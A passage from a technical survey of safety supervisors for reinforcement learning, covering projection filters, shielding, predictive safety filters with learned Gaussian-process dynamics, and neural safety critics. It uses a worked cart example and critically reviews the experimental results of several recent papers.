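Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including the supervisor in training. In the first, the supervisor is part of the environment, the learning algorithm is unchanged, and the critic evaluates proposed actions. In the second, the supervisor is the last layer of the policy, the critic evaluates executed actions, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection. They prove that the best achievable return is the same either way, but the gradient vanishes for different reasons. With the supervisor in the environment, it vanishes only if the critic has learned the flat region accurately,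 and an inaccurate critic may leave a useful slope. With the supervisor in the policy, the algorithm multiplies the gradient by the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposed one. For the cart, this derivative is 1 for proposals below 2/3 and 0 for proposals above it.

Markgraf and colleagues tested the supervisor in the environment and in the policy on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the energy management of a building. With TD3, a refinement of DDPG, and no countermeasures, the supervisor worked better in the environment on every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. Several runs with the supervisor in the policy never converged. They then tried two countermeasures in the policy version. One penalises the size of the current correction, and the other trains a second critic to predict all future corrections. With the better of the two,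 the policy version matched or beat the penalised environment version on all four tasks, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

These results use the best of four weights w for each method, which favours methods sensitive to the weight. On the pendulum, a large weight made the environment version perform much worse. For A2C, an algorithm that samples its actions at random and learns only the values of states, the two arrangements produce identical updates. The penalty helped A2C considerably on the pendulum and the quadrotor but slightly harmed it in the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles.

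In theory, the penalty should not make the best behaviour less attractive. If 2/3 is the best safe action, the agent can propose it without a penalty. But an agent that explores with random noise will often overshoot, and it can reduce its penalties by aiming lower. This may explain the result in the navigation task.

### The effect on long-run performance

In 2020, Sébastien Gros, Mario Zanon and Alberto Bemporad studied how an agent can still reach optimal behaviour when a projection alters its actions. According to a summary by Krasowski and colleagues, Q-learning, which learns the values of actions and derives its policy from them, needs no change if the training data contain the action the agent proposed, but methods that adjust a policy along a gradient must account for the projection.

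Suppose the cart's policy draws its proposals from a bell curve centred on 0.9. It draws 0.95, and the supervisor executes 2/3. If the result is worse than expected, the algorithm makes the action less likely by moving the centre of the curve away from it. Applying this update to the executed action moves the centre upwards, away from 2/3 and further past the limit. The usual formula does not hold here because projection turns a smooth distribution into one with a lump of probability at 2/3. Gros and colleagues proved that the gradient is correct on average if the algorithm combines the probability of proposing 0.95 with the value of executing 2/3.

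Projection can also make a controller that works well by itself perform badly, because the safe action nearest to a good unsafe action may be a bad one. A robot that drives straight at a target behind an obstacle may stop in front of the obstacle, because the supervisor cancels the motion that the controller commands. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, describe such unwanted resting points, along with endless loops and unbounded trajectories, in systems that would always have reached their target under the original controller. For linear systems, they tune the controller and the supervisor together on simulated trajectories. In their obstacle-avoidance examples, this removed the unwanted resting points that attracted nearby trajectories, while the system remained safe. When an obstacle leaves a hole in the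 safe set, however, at least one unwanted resting point is unavoidable, and the best a designer can hope for is one so unstable that the slightest push frees the robot.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that safety need not reduce performance if the agent trains with a perfect supervisor and keeps it afterwards. A perfect supervisor φ passes every action that is certain to keep the next state in the maximal safe set, and replaces every other action with one that is. It may choose the replacement by projection or by switching to a backup.

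The researchers treat the supervisor as part of the environment. In the resulting *filtered decision process*, the agent may propose any action u, but the next state and the reward are those of φ(x, u). They assume the following:

- The maximal safe set is not empty, and every training episode starts in it.
- The dynamics, the rewards and the supervisor do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
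- A perfect supervisor exists.

They also need technical conditions, such as the maximal safe set including its boundary. The theorem then states that the system stays in the maximal safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one. If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, then with the same supervisor it comes within ε of the best return any safe policy can achieve on the real system.

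The proof of the last claim compares two equations. In the filtered process, the best achievable value V satisfies

V(x) = max over all u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ E[V(x⁺)] },

where x⁺ is the state that follows φ(x, u). For an agent that may choose only safe actions, the equation is

V(x) = max over safe u of { r(x, u) + γ E[V(x⁺)] }.

The supervisor turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged, so both maxima are taken over the same executed actions. For the cart at p = 3, v = 2, these are the actions from −1 to 2/3. Since γ is less than 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best values are equal. A policy also earns the same return in the filtered process as on the real system with the supervisor, because the executed actions are the same.

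The theorem is compatible with the findings about lost gradients. It shows that the best safe behaviour remains available to the agent, but an algorithm that follows gradients can still get stuck before finding it. The convergence claim applies only to algorithms that would converge without the supervisor. Proofs of convergence exist for Q-learning with a table of values, for example, but not in general for the deep neural networks used in practice.

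Few real supervisors meet the other assumptions, and most are more cautious than a perfect one. For example, a predictive filter with a short horizon limits the cart's speed even far from the wall, and training cannot recover the lost time. The proof still works if the supervisor's smaller safe set replaces the maximal one, but it then guarantees only the best return among the policies that this supervisor permits.

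A supervisor that falls back on a stored plan can treat the same state differently at different times, which violates the requirement that the supervisor stay fixed. The designer can fix this by including the stored plan in the state. Gaussian noise is harder to handle because, in general, safety then cannot be guaranteed from any state, so the maximal safe set is empty.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

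Oh and colleagues tested the approach with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without touching four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible while staying inside a surrounding wall.

They used two imperfect supervisors. One relied on a neural network's estimate of how safe the proposed action was. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback controller, and accepted the action only if the car slowed almost to a standstill without a violation. The second is a form of model predictive shielding.

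The agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy algorithm. The baselines were SAC without a supervisor, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which keeps the expected total cost within a budget. The researchers ran each method five times and counted violations over 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle:

| Method | Violations during training | Return in Goal | Return in Circle |
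|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with simulated fallback | None | About the same as SAC alone | Highest |
| SAC with learned safety estimate | Some, but fewer than either baseline | About the same as SAC alone | Similar to SAC alone |
| SAC alone | Most in Circle | High | Clearly below the best |
| CPO | Most in Goal | Much lower, catching up with longer training | Very low, later similar to SAC alone |

In Circle, the agent with the simulated fallback also learned fastest. The task rewards speed close to a wall, so an unsupervised agent wastes many attempts on crashes. In Goal, the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway, and the supervisor made less difference to how fast the agent learned.

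The zero violations are convincing for this simulator because the supervisor checked each proposal against the same dynamics that the car would follow. However, the count covers only the driving agent's training. The researchers had already trained the fallback controller for two million steps, at least thirteen times as long. That effort is worthwhile if many tasks use the same supervisor, but doing it on a real car instead of in a simulator would be dangerous.

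The comparison with CPO is weaker. CPO's networks had 64 neurons per layer and the SAC agents' networks had 256, although the paper describes all methods as having identical capacity. CPO also learns on-policy and usually needs more steps, so a fixed number of steps favours SAC. The comparison with SAC alone does not have these problems and supports the main point that a good supervisor need not reduce the final return.

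### Faster learning with a supervisor that looks ahead

Whether a supervisor speeds up learning may depend on how far ahead it predicts. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal between obstacles. The supervisor predicts the path the robot would take if it came to a stop, and requires that path to stay clear of every obstacle detected by the robot's laser scanner. This involves 2,400 distances, one for each of 120 laser beams at each of 20 moments during the stop. The supervisor combines them into a single inequality, so a formula gives the corrected command. This takes about 2.5 milliseconds, even for 100 robots at once. An optimiser that treats each distance as a separate condition needs 31 milliseconds for one robot and 2.5 seconds for 100, which would make training with many parallel robots very slow.

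Cinun and Hu measured how many steps of experience each method needed to reach a success rate of 90%, with five repetitions. The figures for the first two rows follow from the percentage savings they report:

| Training | Steps to 90% success |
|---|---|
| No supervisor | About 5.9 million |
| Supervisor that checks only the present state | About 6.2 million |
| Supervisor that predicts the stop, with formula | 4.06 million |
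| Supervisor that predicts the stop, with optimiser | 4.13 million |

A supervisor without prediction did not speed up learning. Like the naive cart supervisor, it can intervene too late, and the agent then loses the rest of the episode. The formula and the optimiser gave almost the same result, so the faster learning comes from predicting the stop.

They also examined the gradient through the supervisor. One version of the agent used the exact derivative of the correction. Another used the same supervisor but treated the correction as constant, as if each change in the proposal changed the executed action by the same amount. On unfamiliar maps, the success rates were as follows:

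| Difference from the training maps | Exact derivative | Correction treated as constant |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 98.8% | 89.8% |
| Medium | 88.6% | 41.6% |
| High | 61.4% | 6.2% |

The cart example suggests a reason. If the reward favours more speed than is safe, the exact derivative is zero for proposals above 2/3, so training leaves them unchanged. With the simplified derivative, the proposal keeps increasing even though the executed action no longer changes, and the agent learns to rely on ever larger corrections.

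The robot also received a penalty for the supervisor's corrections. When Cinun and Hu removed this penalty and kept the exact derivative, success fell from 98.8% to 95.6% on the most familiar of the three maps but rose from 61.4% to 76.2% on the least familiar. These results and those from Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task suggest that designers should test the penalty on each task instead of adding it by default.

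The failures on the least familiar map happened with the supervisor switched on. The supervisor's proof covers a simplified continuous-time model of the robot's position and commands, checked at selected moments. The researchers counted falls as failures, but the proof does not cover the legs.

### Keeping or removing the supervisor

The theorem of Oh and colleagues holds only if the supervisor stays in place after training. If 2/3 is the cart's best safe action at p = 3, v = 2, proposing +1 is just as good in the filtered process. An agent can learn to propose +1 there, achieve the best possible return, and then hit the wall when it runs without the supervisor. It has a reason to prefer 2/3 only if training penalizes corrections.

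Keeping the same supervisor avoids this danger and lets the agent adapt to it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, did this for a game where two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a supervisor against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the players with this supervisor and kept it for the matches. In simulated tournaments with 3,900 games per pair of methods, their agents had the highest win rate among nine methods and were the hardest to exploit.

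The theorem also extends to two players. If neither player can gain by changing strategy in the filtered game, then neither can gain in the real game by switching to another safe strategy, because the supervisor leaves safe strategies unchanged. The result assumes perfect supervisors and an opponent who also plays safely.

Some designers want to remove the supervisor, for instance because the final machine lacks the computing power to run it. Cinun and Hu tested several agents on their training maps with and without the supervisors they had trained with:

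| Agent | Success with supervisor | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 99.7% | 95.1% |
| Supervisor that checks only the present state | 90.1% | 76.6% |
| CBF-RL, which also rewards safe behaviour | 84.8% | 84.3% |

SAFTER's agent had learned most of what the supervisor enforced, but its failure rate rose from 0.3% to 4.9%. The CBF-RL agent depended least on its supervisor, perhaps because it had learned from the additional reward to avoid danger by itself, but it was less successful overall than SAFTER.

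In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) planned from the start to remove the supervisor. They trained an agent to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car around a track at constant speed. The supervisor checked whether the car's predicted position and direction were in a stored safe set. If the agent's steering was unsafe, a simple controller steered the car back towards the middle of the track. Each intervention counted as the end of an episode and carried a penalty of −1, though the car kept driving. The agent therefore did not learn that a safe continuation follows an unsafe action, which the invented records in the suspension study wrongly showed.

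In simulation, the supervised agents trained for 6,000 steps and the unsupervised agents for 40,000. With the supervisor removed, the supervised agents completed 95% of their test laps on a track modelled on Monaco, compared with 70% for the unsupervised agents. The researchers then trained an agent from scratch on the physical car. It drove two laps, about 800 steps, in ten minutes including pauses for computation, and never crashed. It could then drive without the supervisor, with a lap time of 32.5 seconds, compared with 35.5 seconds for an agent trained in simulation and transferred to the car.

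This is strong evidence that a supervisor makes training on a real machine practical, but weaker evidence that it produces better drivers, because the two groups also had different rewards. The unsupervised agents earned rewards for progress along the track, while the supervised ones received only the penalty for interventions. That penalty was enough because the car always moved at the same speed, so an agent that avoided interventions also completed laps. If the agent had also controlled the speed, it could have avoided every penalty by stopping the car.

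## Learning the dynamics while staying safe

The supervisors described so far receive a dynamics model and a disturbance bound from the designer before training starts. If nobody can write down accurate equations, the supervisor can estimate the dynamics from recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. The model's error is then small where the system has been and large elsewhere. The model also changes during training, so a backup plan that was safe under the old model may fail the test under the new one.

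### Gaussian processes and confidence bounds

Suppose the cart's track is not level, and its slope pushes the cart by an unknown amount g(p) that depends on the position:

v⁺ = v + u + g(p).

After each step, the supervisor can compute v⁺ − v − u, which equals g(p) plus measurement noise. A *Gaussian process* turns such measurements into an estimate of g at every position, with a standard deviation that expresses the uncertainty. The designer first chooses a kernel, which specifies how closely the values of g at two positions are related. A common choice is

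k(p, p′) = s² exp(−(p − p′)² / 2ℓ²),

where s is the typical size of g and ℓ is roughly the distance over which g changes noticeably. The estimate μ and the standard deviation σ are then

μ(p) = kᵀ(K + η²I)⁻¹ y

σ(p)² = k(p, p) − kᵀ(K + η²I)⁻¹ k.

Here y lists the measurements, k the kernel values between p and the measured positions, and K the kernel values among the measured positions, while η is the size of the noise. The value of σ is small near the data and returns to s far from it. Schoellig and colleagues note that computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data multiplies the time by eight.

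A supervisor needs a bound that holds everywhere at once. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use one that for a single unknown function reads

|g(p) − μ(p)| ≤ βσ(p), with β = B + √( ln det(I + K/η²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds at every position and after every update, provided that g's norm, as defined by the kernel, is at most B. A function that changes quickly compared with ℓ has a large norm, so B in effect limits how rough g can be. The designer has to know B in advance.

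For the cart, let s = 0.1, ℓ = 2, η = 0.02, B = 1 and δ = 0.05. The supervisor takes one measurement, −0.06 at p = 3:

| Position | Estimate μ | Standard deviation σ | Error bound before | Error bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.058 | 0.020 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 5 | −0.035 | 0.080 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 9 | −0.001 | 0.100 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The bound shrinks at p = 3 but grows at p = 9, where the measurement provides almost no information about the track and the factor β has risen from 3.4 to 4.0.

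### From an error bound to a tube

An error bound for one step has to become a bound for a whole plan. If the model's prediction of the cart's speed can be wrong by 0.1 at every step, the errors add up, and after ten steps the cart can be 4.5 units from its planned position. A feedback correction prevents this. Suppose the cart adds to each planned action

−(position error) − 2 × (speed error).

| Steps ahead | Largest position error without correction | With correction |
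|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 |

The speed error stays below 0.2. The states within these distances of the planned path form a *tube*, and the true state stays inside it as long as the error bound is correct. Constraint tightening keeps the whole tube on the safe side of the wall by having the supervisor plan against p ≤ 9.9. The correction can use up to 0.3, so planned actions must also stay between −0.7 and 0.7. From a speed of 2.1, the planned stop now takes 4.2 units instead of 3.3. With this correction, an error bound of a third would use all the available braking and leave none for the plan, so a supervisor with a poor model can do very little until it has learned a better one.

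### The predictive safety filter with an uncertain model

The full version of the predictive safety filter by Wabersich and Zeilinger tightens the limits gradually along the plan. They scale every limit so that it reads a·x ≤ 1 and require the state planned i steps ahead to satisfy

a·x ≤ 1 − ε_i, where ε_i = ε(1 + √ρ + √ρ² + … + √ρ^(i−1)).

The designer chooses ε. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well a feedback controller can pull the system back to a planned path, and a smaller ρ means a faster return. The supervisor never runs this controller, because the proof only requires that one exists.

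After one step, the system is slightly off its old plan. Feedback could steer it along the rest of that plan, and the deviation i steps later would be at most a constant times √ρ^i. The state now i steps ahead was i + 1 steps ahead when the supervisor made the plan, so it has the larger margin ε_i + √ρ^i ε. If the model error is small enough, the term √ρ^i ε covers the deviation and leaves the required margin ε_i. The rest of the old plan, corrected by feedback, therefore still passes the test with a horizon one step shorter, as in the version for exact models.

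The filter allows plans only through states and actions where the model's uncertainty is below a set limit. This avoids the need for a single error bound for the whole state space, which would have to cover the least explored region and make every plan too cautious. As data arrive, the uncertainty falls below the limit in more of the state space.

The theorem states that for every ε there is a limit on the model error below which the system satisfies all constraints at every step with a chosen probability, provided a plan exists at the start. It does not give a convenient value for this limit, so Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest lowering it until all simulated runs satisfy the tightened constraints.

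The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) without leaving the range from −60° to 185°. Gravity exerts a torque of 0.74 newton-metres on the pendulum when it is horizontal, and the motor delivers only 0.6, so the pendulum has to swing backwards first to gain momentum. The learner adjusted only the time at which the motor switches from full torque backwards to full torque forwards. An episode lasted 70 steps of 0.05 seconds, and the supervisor planned 20 steps ahead. Every plan had to end with the pendulum hanging within 30° of vertical and moving slowly, where it is safe with the motor off.

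The model was a linear combination of nine terms, such as the angle and its third and fifth powers. It was first fitted to a small amount of data from around the hanging position, then updated after each episode. After eight episodes, about 30 seconds, the pendulum reached the upright position without having violated a limit. The supervisor intervened less often as the model improved. Without the supervisor, the same learner violated the limits.

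With the paper's settings, ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the upper limit falls from 185° to 149° ten steps ahead and to 114° twenty steps ahead. This has little effect here because every plan has to return to the hanging position anyway, but a plan of 58 steps would have no room left.

The test shows that the method can work with very little data, but the theorem does not strictly cover the test. The researchers chose the tightening by simulation, and they limited the standard deviation itself, without multiplying it by a factor like β. A normally distributed error exceeds one standard deviation about a third of the time. The theorem also assumes a fixed model, but the experiment updated it between episodes. Updating does no harm if each episode starts with the pendulum hanging, where a backup plan is always available, but a machine that learns without such restarts lacks this protection.

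### When new data invalidate the old plan

In the cart example, the cart is at p = 8 with v = 1.3, and the supervisor still uses the error bound of 0.34 from before the first measurement. In the worst case, full braking reduces the speed by 0.66 per step, and the cart stops at about 9.9. When the supervisor adds the measurement from p = 3 to its model, the bound near the wall rises to 0.40. Full braking is then guaranteed to reduce the speed by only 0.60 per step, and in the worst case the cart reaches 10.1. The supervisor's problem no longer has a solution, even though the track has not changed and the measurement was accurate.

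Prajapat and colleagues repair this by never discarding an earlier bound. After n updates, their set of plausible models is

F_n = { f : |f(z) − μ_m(z)| ≤ β_m σ_m(z) for all z and every m = 0, 1, …, n },

where z stands for a state and action together. Each update can only remove models from the set. A plan that is safe under every model in the old set is therefore safe under every model in the new one, and recursive feasibility survives the update. At p = 9, the cart's supervisor keeps the bound of 0.34. This costs nothing in confidence, because the probability 1 − δ already covers all updates together.

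The set of safe states in which plans must end may grow but never shrink. The assumptions about it are demanding:

- The system starts in a known safe set, and a known controller keeps it there, with a margin, under every plausible model.
- Within this set, the agent can steer from any state to any other in a limited number of steps.
- The noise is bounded, and the designer knows the bound.
- The dynamics satisfy the roughness limit B, and small changes in state or action have limited effects.

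To explore, the agent looks for a plan that is safe under every plausible model and that, under at least one of them, passes through a state where the uncertainty is still large. The true dynamics can differ from that model, so the agent may never reach that state. If the true path stays close to the predicted one, the agent collects data near the uncertain state; otherwise, the data reveal where along the path the model was wrong.

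Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never violates a constraint and exploration ends after a finite number of updates. By then, the agent can certify essentially every manoeuvre that is safe with a margin ε under the true dynamics, if a continuous series of such manoeuvres connects it to those already certified. The agent cannot certify a safe manoeuvre without such a connection, because it would have to try unsafe ones to find it. The margin ε cannot be smaller than an amount proportional to the noise.

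Their second algorithm, SageDynX, explores only where better knowledge could raise the reward. It computes the highest reward that any plausible model allows and the reward it can guarantee under all of them, and stops exploring once the two are close. If the model is already accurate inside the safe set, the resulting policy comes within a constant times ε of the best safe reward over a fixed horizon. The number of measurements grows slightly faster than 1/ε², and the researchers show that no algorithm can do much better for the kernel used above. However, if small differences between states grow over time, their bound increases exponentially with the horizon.

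In simulation, a drone with six state variables and a car with four had to follow a path. Over ten repetitions, SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much tracking error as either a controller that never updated its model or one that explored first and used the model afterwards. The car's controller took 32 milliseconds per computation. It represented the set of models with a finite number of sampled functions, so the guarantee for the simulated systems depends on those samples covering the set.

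### Shielding with a learned model

Model predictive shielding needs a model to simulate its backup controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) learns that model while the agent trains. The supervisor applies the usual shielding test, except that each prediction is an ellipsoid of likely states instead of a point. It accepts a proposed action only if every ellipsoid satisfies the constraints and the last one lies inside an invariant set.

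The proof allows a small probability of error at each step and adds up these probabilities over the episode. If the probability is 0.0001 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 0.90. Checking such a small probability by random sampling would take about 46,000 simulated trajectories per decision, so the researchers compute the ellipsoids with formulas instead.

The method was tested on ten simulated tasks, with five runs each, including balancing a pole, driving around obstacles and controlling a hopping robot. Of the four comparison methods, ordinary and dynamic shielding received the exact dynamics with no noise, while CPO and PPO-Lag (which adjusts a penalty for violations during training) received no model.

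| Method | Knowledge of the dynamics | Share of safe episodes after training |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery-based shielding | Learned | 100% in all ten tasks |
| Ordinary and dynamic shielding | Exact | 100% in all ten tasks |
| CPO | None | 90% to 100% |
| PPO-Lag | None | 0% to 100% |

Among the methods that were always safe, recovery-based shielding had or tied for the highest average return in seven tasks. Several of its leads were smaller than the spread between runs. In one pole-balancing task that rewards movement, recovery-based shielding earned 31 points, compared with 65 for dynamic shielding and 152 for CPO, which was safe in 98% of episodes.

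The table describes the end of training, but Goodall and Belardinelli report that violations happened early on, while the model was still inaccurate. On the hopping robot, which has 11 state variables, the supervisor overrode the agent at every step. The robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for survival. They attribute the constant overrides to the small invariant set around the standing position.

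There is also some reason to doubt the stated probabilities. The proof assumes that predictions many steps ahead are normally distributed, but in the researchers' own checks on the obstacle tasks, the predictions failed a normality test at every step from the twelfth to the twentieth. The departures were small, but a probability of 0.0001 depends on the extreme tails of the distribution. The ellipsoids are also too small. Their radius of 3.7 standard deviations is correct for a single variable, but with four state variables it covers only about 99.2% of the probability, not 99.99%. The perfect results are good evidence that the method works on these tasks, but they do not confirm the stated bound.

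### Dynamics that are known but random

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) addresses a different kind of uncertainty. The supervisor is given the system's equations and the probability distribution of the disturbance, but not the values the disturbance will take. The backup controller plans a path to a resting point and keeps correcting the system towards that path. To check a state, the supervisor simulates this recovery many times with random disturbances and draws a box around all the simulated states at each step. The boxes form a tube, and the state passes if the tube satisfies the constraints and ends in an invariant set.

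The number of simulations determines how reliable a box is. For four state variables and the 1,500 samples in their experiments, their formula guarantees with 99% confidence that a box contains at least 84% of the possible states. Each box can therefore miss up to 16%, which adds up to more than 100% over seven boxes, so the formula guarantees nothing about a recovery of that length. The formula is pessimistic, and the true coverage is probably much better.

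Even with unlimited samples, the theorem covers only the next step. If the present state is recoverable with high probability, the next one very probably is too. Li and Bastani explain that no stronger guarantee is possible when a large disturbance can occur at any step. However, the disturbances in their tests never exceeded 0.01, and the robust methods of the earlier sections can give a permanent guarantee when disturbances are bounded.

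Computing new boxes for every decision was too slow, so they computed the boxes once, from one starting state, and reused them everywhere. They also estimated the invariant set from long simulations without proving it was invariant. They acknowledge that these shortcuts "break our theoretical guarantees". With the shortcuts, the supervisor kept a pole on a cart and two kinds of moving particle safe in all 150 runs of each system. On the hardest system, the chance of reaching the goal fell by about 20%. Ordinary shielding, which ignores the disturbance, was only slightly safer than no supervisor. The experiment therefore supports planning with a tube, but the evidence for safety comes from the test runs rather than the theorem.

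### The need for a safe start

Before the first measurement, a supervisor has only its assumptions to go on. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Their own method draws a number of plausible models and accepts a policy only if it stays within a cost budget under all of them. (This limits the expected cost, not every step.) All five methods start with substantial knowledge:

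| Method | Known to be safe at the start | Assumption about the unknown part |
|---|---|---|
| Wabersich and Zeilinger | A terminal set with a controller, and a first plan that reaches it | A correct error bound for the model |
| Prajapat and colleagues | A set that a known controller never leaves | Roughness limit B, bounded noise |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | A linear backup controller and its invariant set | Smooth dynamics, a well-calibrated model |
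| Li and Bastani | A controller and an invariant set around a resting point | Known equations and disturbance distribution |
| Vignola and colleagues | At least one policy within budget under every initial model | Roughness limit B |

One reply is that the agent can start with a very small safe set. It stays near known states, measures the dynamics there, and widens the set step by step. Suppose the cart is at p = 3, where it has measured a push of zero, and the designer knows that the push changes by at most 0.2 per unit of distance. At p = 5 the push is then at most 0.4, which leaves at least 0.6 of the braking force. The cart can creep to p = 5, measure again, and continue.

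This largely removes the need for data collected in advance, because the agent gathers its own, as SageDynX does. The pendulum needed little more than a few measurements near its resting position. Goodall and Belardinelli's algorithm instead begins with random experience, so one would expect violations early on.

The need for a safe starting set shrinks but does not disappear. A hanging pendulum or a parked cart is safe with the motor off, so the designer can name a first safe state with almost no knowledge of the dynamics. A hopping robot, however, falls over unless a controller already balances it. Goodall and Belardinelli derived their balancing controller from the simulator's equations, which a designer would not have for a robot whose dynamics are unknown.

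Every step of the widening relies on the smoothness assumption. Two tracks could be identical up to p = 6, after which one continues level and the other drops steeply. Measurements from the first six units would be the same on both, so they could not show which track the cart is on. Only the assumption that the push changes by at most 0.2 per unit excludes the drop, and if that assumption is false, the supervisor will approve the step that takes the cart over the edge. Measurements can refute the limit if two nearby values differ too much, but they cannot confirm it for places the cart has not visited.

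Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that learns the height of a wavy road from measurements with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process with well-chosen settings gave high uncertainty inside the gap, but with the wrong settings its predictions there were biased and overconfident.

A cautious designer can choose a generous limit B, but in the method of Vignola and colleagues, the number of sampled models needed for a proof grows exponentially with B². For four state variables and 95% confidence, B = 2 requires at least 9,000 samples and B = 4 requires more than 10¹⁴. They report that far fewer samples produced safe policies in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller samples.

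## Learned safe sets for systems without usable equations

The methods described so far become impractical when the state has dozens of variables or nobody has a compact model. A humanoid robot with 29 joints has at least 58 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and the forces on it change abruptly whenever a foot meets the ground. A simulator can still produce as many trial runs as the designer wants, so designers use these runs to train a neural network to estimate how safe each action is. This works for much larger systems, but the estimate doesn't prove that an action is safe.

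### The safety critic

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability stores each state's safety value, the smallest future margin under the safest possible behaviour, on a grid. A supervisor without a dynamics model needs a value for each action instead, because it can't predict which state the action leads to. The *safety critic* Q(x, u) is the smallest margin that will occur if the system executes u now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

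Q(x, u) = min { g(x), max over u′ of Q(x⁺, u′) },

where g(x) is the present margin and x⁺ the next state. For the cart at p = 3, v = 2, Q is 4 for full braking, 2 for coasting, 0 for a push of 2/3 and −1 for a push of 1. An action is safe exactly when Q is at least zero.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train two networks together. One is the critic. The other is a backup policy, which supplies the safest action in each state, because searching over all actions of a humanoid would take too long. For every recorded step from x to x⁺, training moves the critic's estimate towards

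y = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min { g(x), Q(x⁺, backup action in x⁺) },

and adjusts the backup policy towards actions that the critic rates as safer. (The paper uses the opposite sign, so that positive values mean harm.)

The discount factor γ is there because the original equation has many solutions. A critic that gave every action the value −100 would satisfy it in every state with a margin above −100. With γ below 1, the solution is unique, but it differs from the true safety value. Each step mixes in some of the present margin, so a distant crash counts for less. For the cart at p = 3, v = 2, even a perfectly trained critic would give the following results:

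| Discount factor | Value of a push of 1 | Largest action accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true value) | −1 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | −0.82 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | +0.66 | 1 |

After a push of 0.72, the cart passes the wall by about 0.15 even under full braking. With γ = 0.9, the supervisor approves this push. The error is always an overestimate of safety.

### What an estimation error does to the proof

Recursive feasibility requires every accepted action to lead to a state where some action will again pass the test. The exact critic has this property because, by the Bellman equation, if Q(x, u) ≥ 0 then some u′ has Q(x⁺, u′) ≥ 0. A trained network satisfies the equation only approximately. Suppose the critic is 0.1 too high at p = 3, v = 2. The supervisor then accepts a push of 0.7, whose true value is −0.1, and no later action can keep the cart from passing the wall.

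A single unsafe state that the critic rates as safe is enough to cause a failure. Training reduces the critic's average squared error, but a small average does not bound the largest error. An agent that earns more reward near the safety limit is also likely to reach states where the critic overestimates safety.

Requiring a margin helps only partly. If the designer knew that the critic was never wrong by more than e, the supervisor could accept only actions with an estimate of at least e, and every accepted action would be safe. However, in the next state even the best action might have a true value between 0 and 2e, so every estimate could fall below e. The supervisor would then have to choose among rejected actions, and the one with the highest estimate may be unsafe even though a safe one exists. Designers also seldom know e for a neural network.

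A supervisor depends much less on the critic if it simulates the backup policy before accepting an action, as in model predictive shielding. Poor training then makes the supervisor more cautious instead of less safe. This fits the Safety Gymnasium results, where only the supervisor with a simulated fallback avoided all violations. The guarantee depends on a proven terminal set and an accurate simulator that runs faster than real time, and a designer may have neither for a humanoid among people.

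### Verifying a filter after training

Another option is to choose a network simple enough to analyse. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* keeps the quadratic programme of the predictive safety filter but uses reinforcement learning to set the numbers in its constraints, which an engineer would normally derive from a model. During training, ten iterations of a solver act as the layers of the network.

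To verify the result, the designer proposes a polytope of states and searches for the worst case, which is the state in the polytope and the proposed action for which the filter's output takes the next state furthest outside. The filter's output is itself the solution of an optimisation problem, so the theorem replaces that inner problem with its optimality conditions, leaving a single problem. This problem is not convex and is hard to solve exactly, but a convex relaxation gives a bound on the worst case. If the bound shows that even the worst case stays inside the polytope, the polytope is invariant whatever the agent proposes.

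The filter learns without a model, but the proof assumes an exact linear model with no disturbance. The proof also assumes that the solver runs until it converges, so it does not cover a filter that stops after ten iterations. The search for the worst case excludes states where the learned programme has no solution, so the designer has to rule them out separately. The theorem also does not guarantee that the executed action is within the actuator's limits.

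The experiments report violations but no computed certificate for any trained filter. One of the test systems has the same equations as the cart, with position and speed both limited to between −0.5 and 0.5. That whole square could never pass the check, because a cart at p = 0.5, v = 0.5 will be at p = 1 one step later. The designer would have to find a smaller set first. The proposed actions came from an ordinary controller with added noise, and the table gives the share of steps with a violation at the highest noise level:

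| Supervisor | Cart | Cart balancing a pole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 85.3% |
| Predictive safety filter | No solution | No solution |
| Ordinary neural network | 17.7% | 9.6% |
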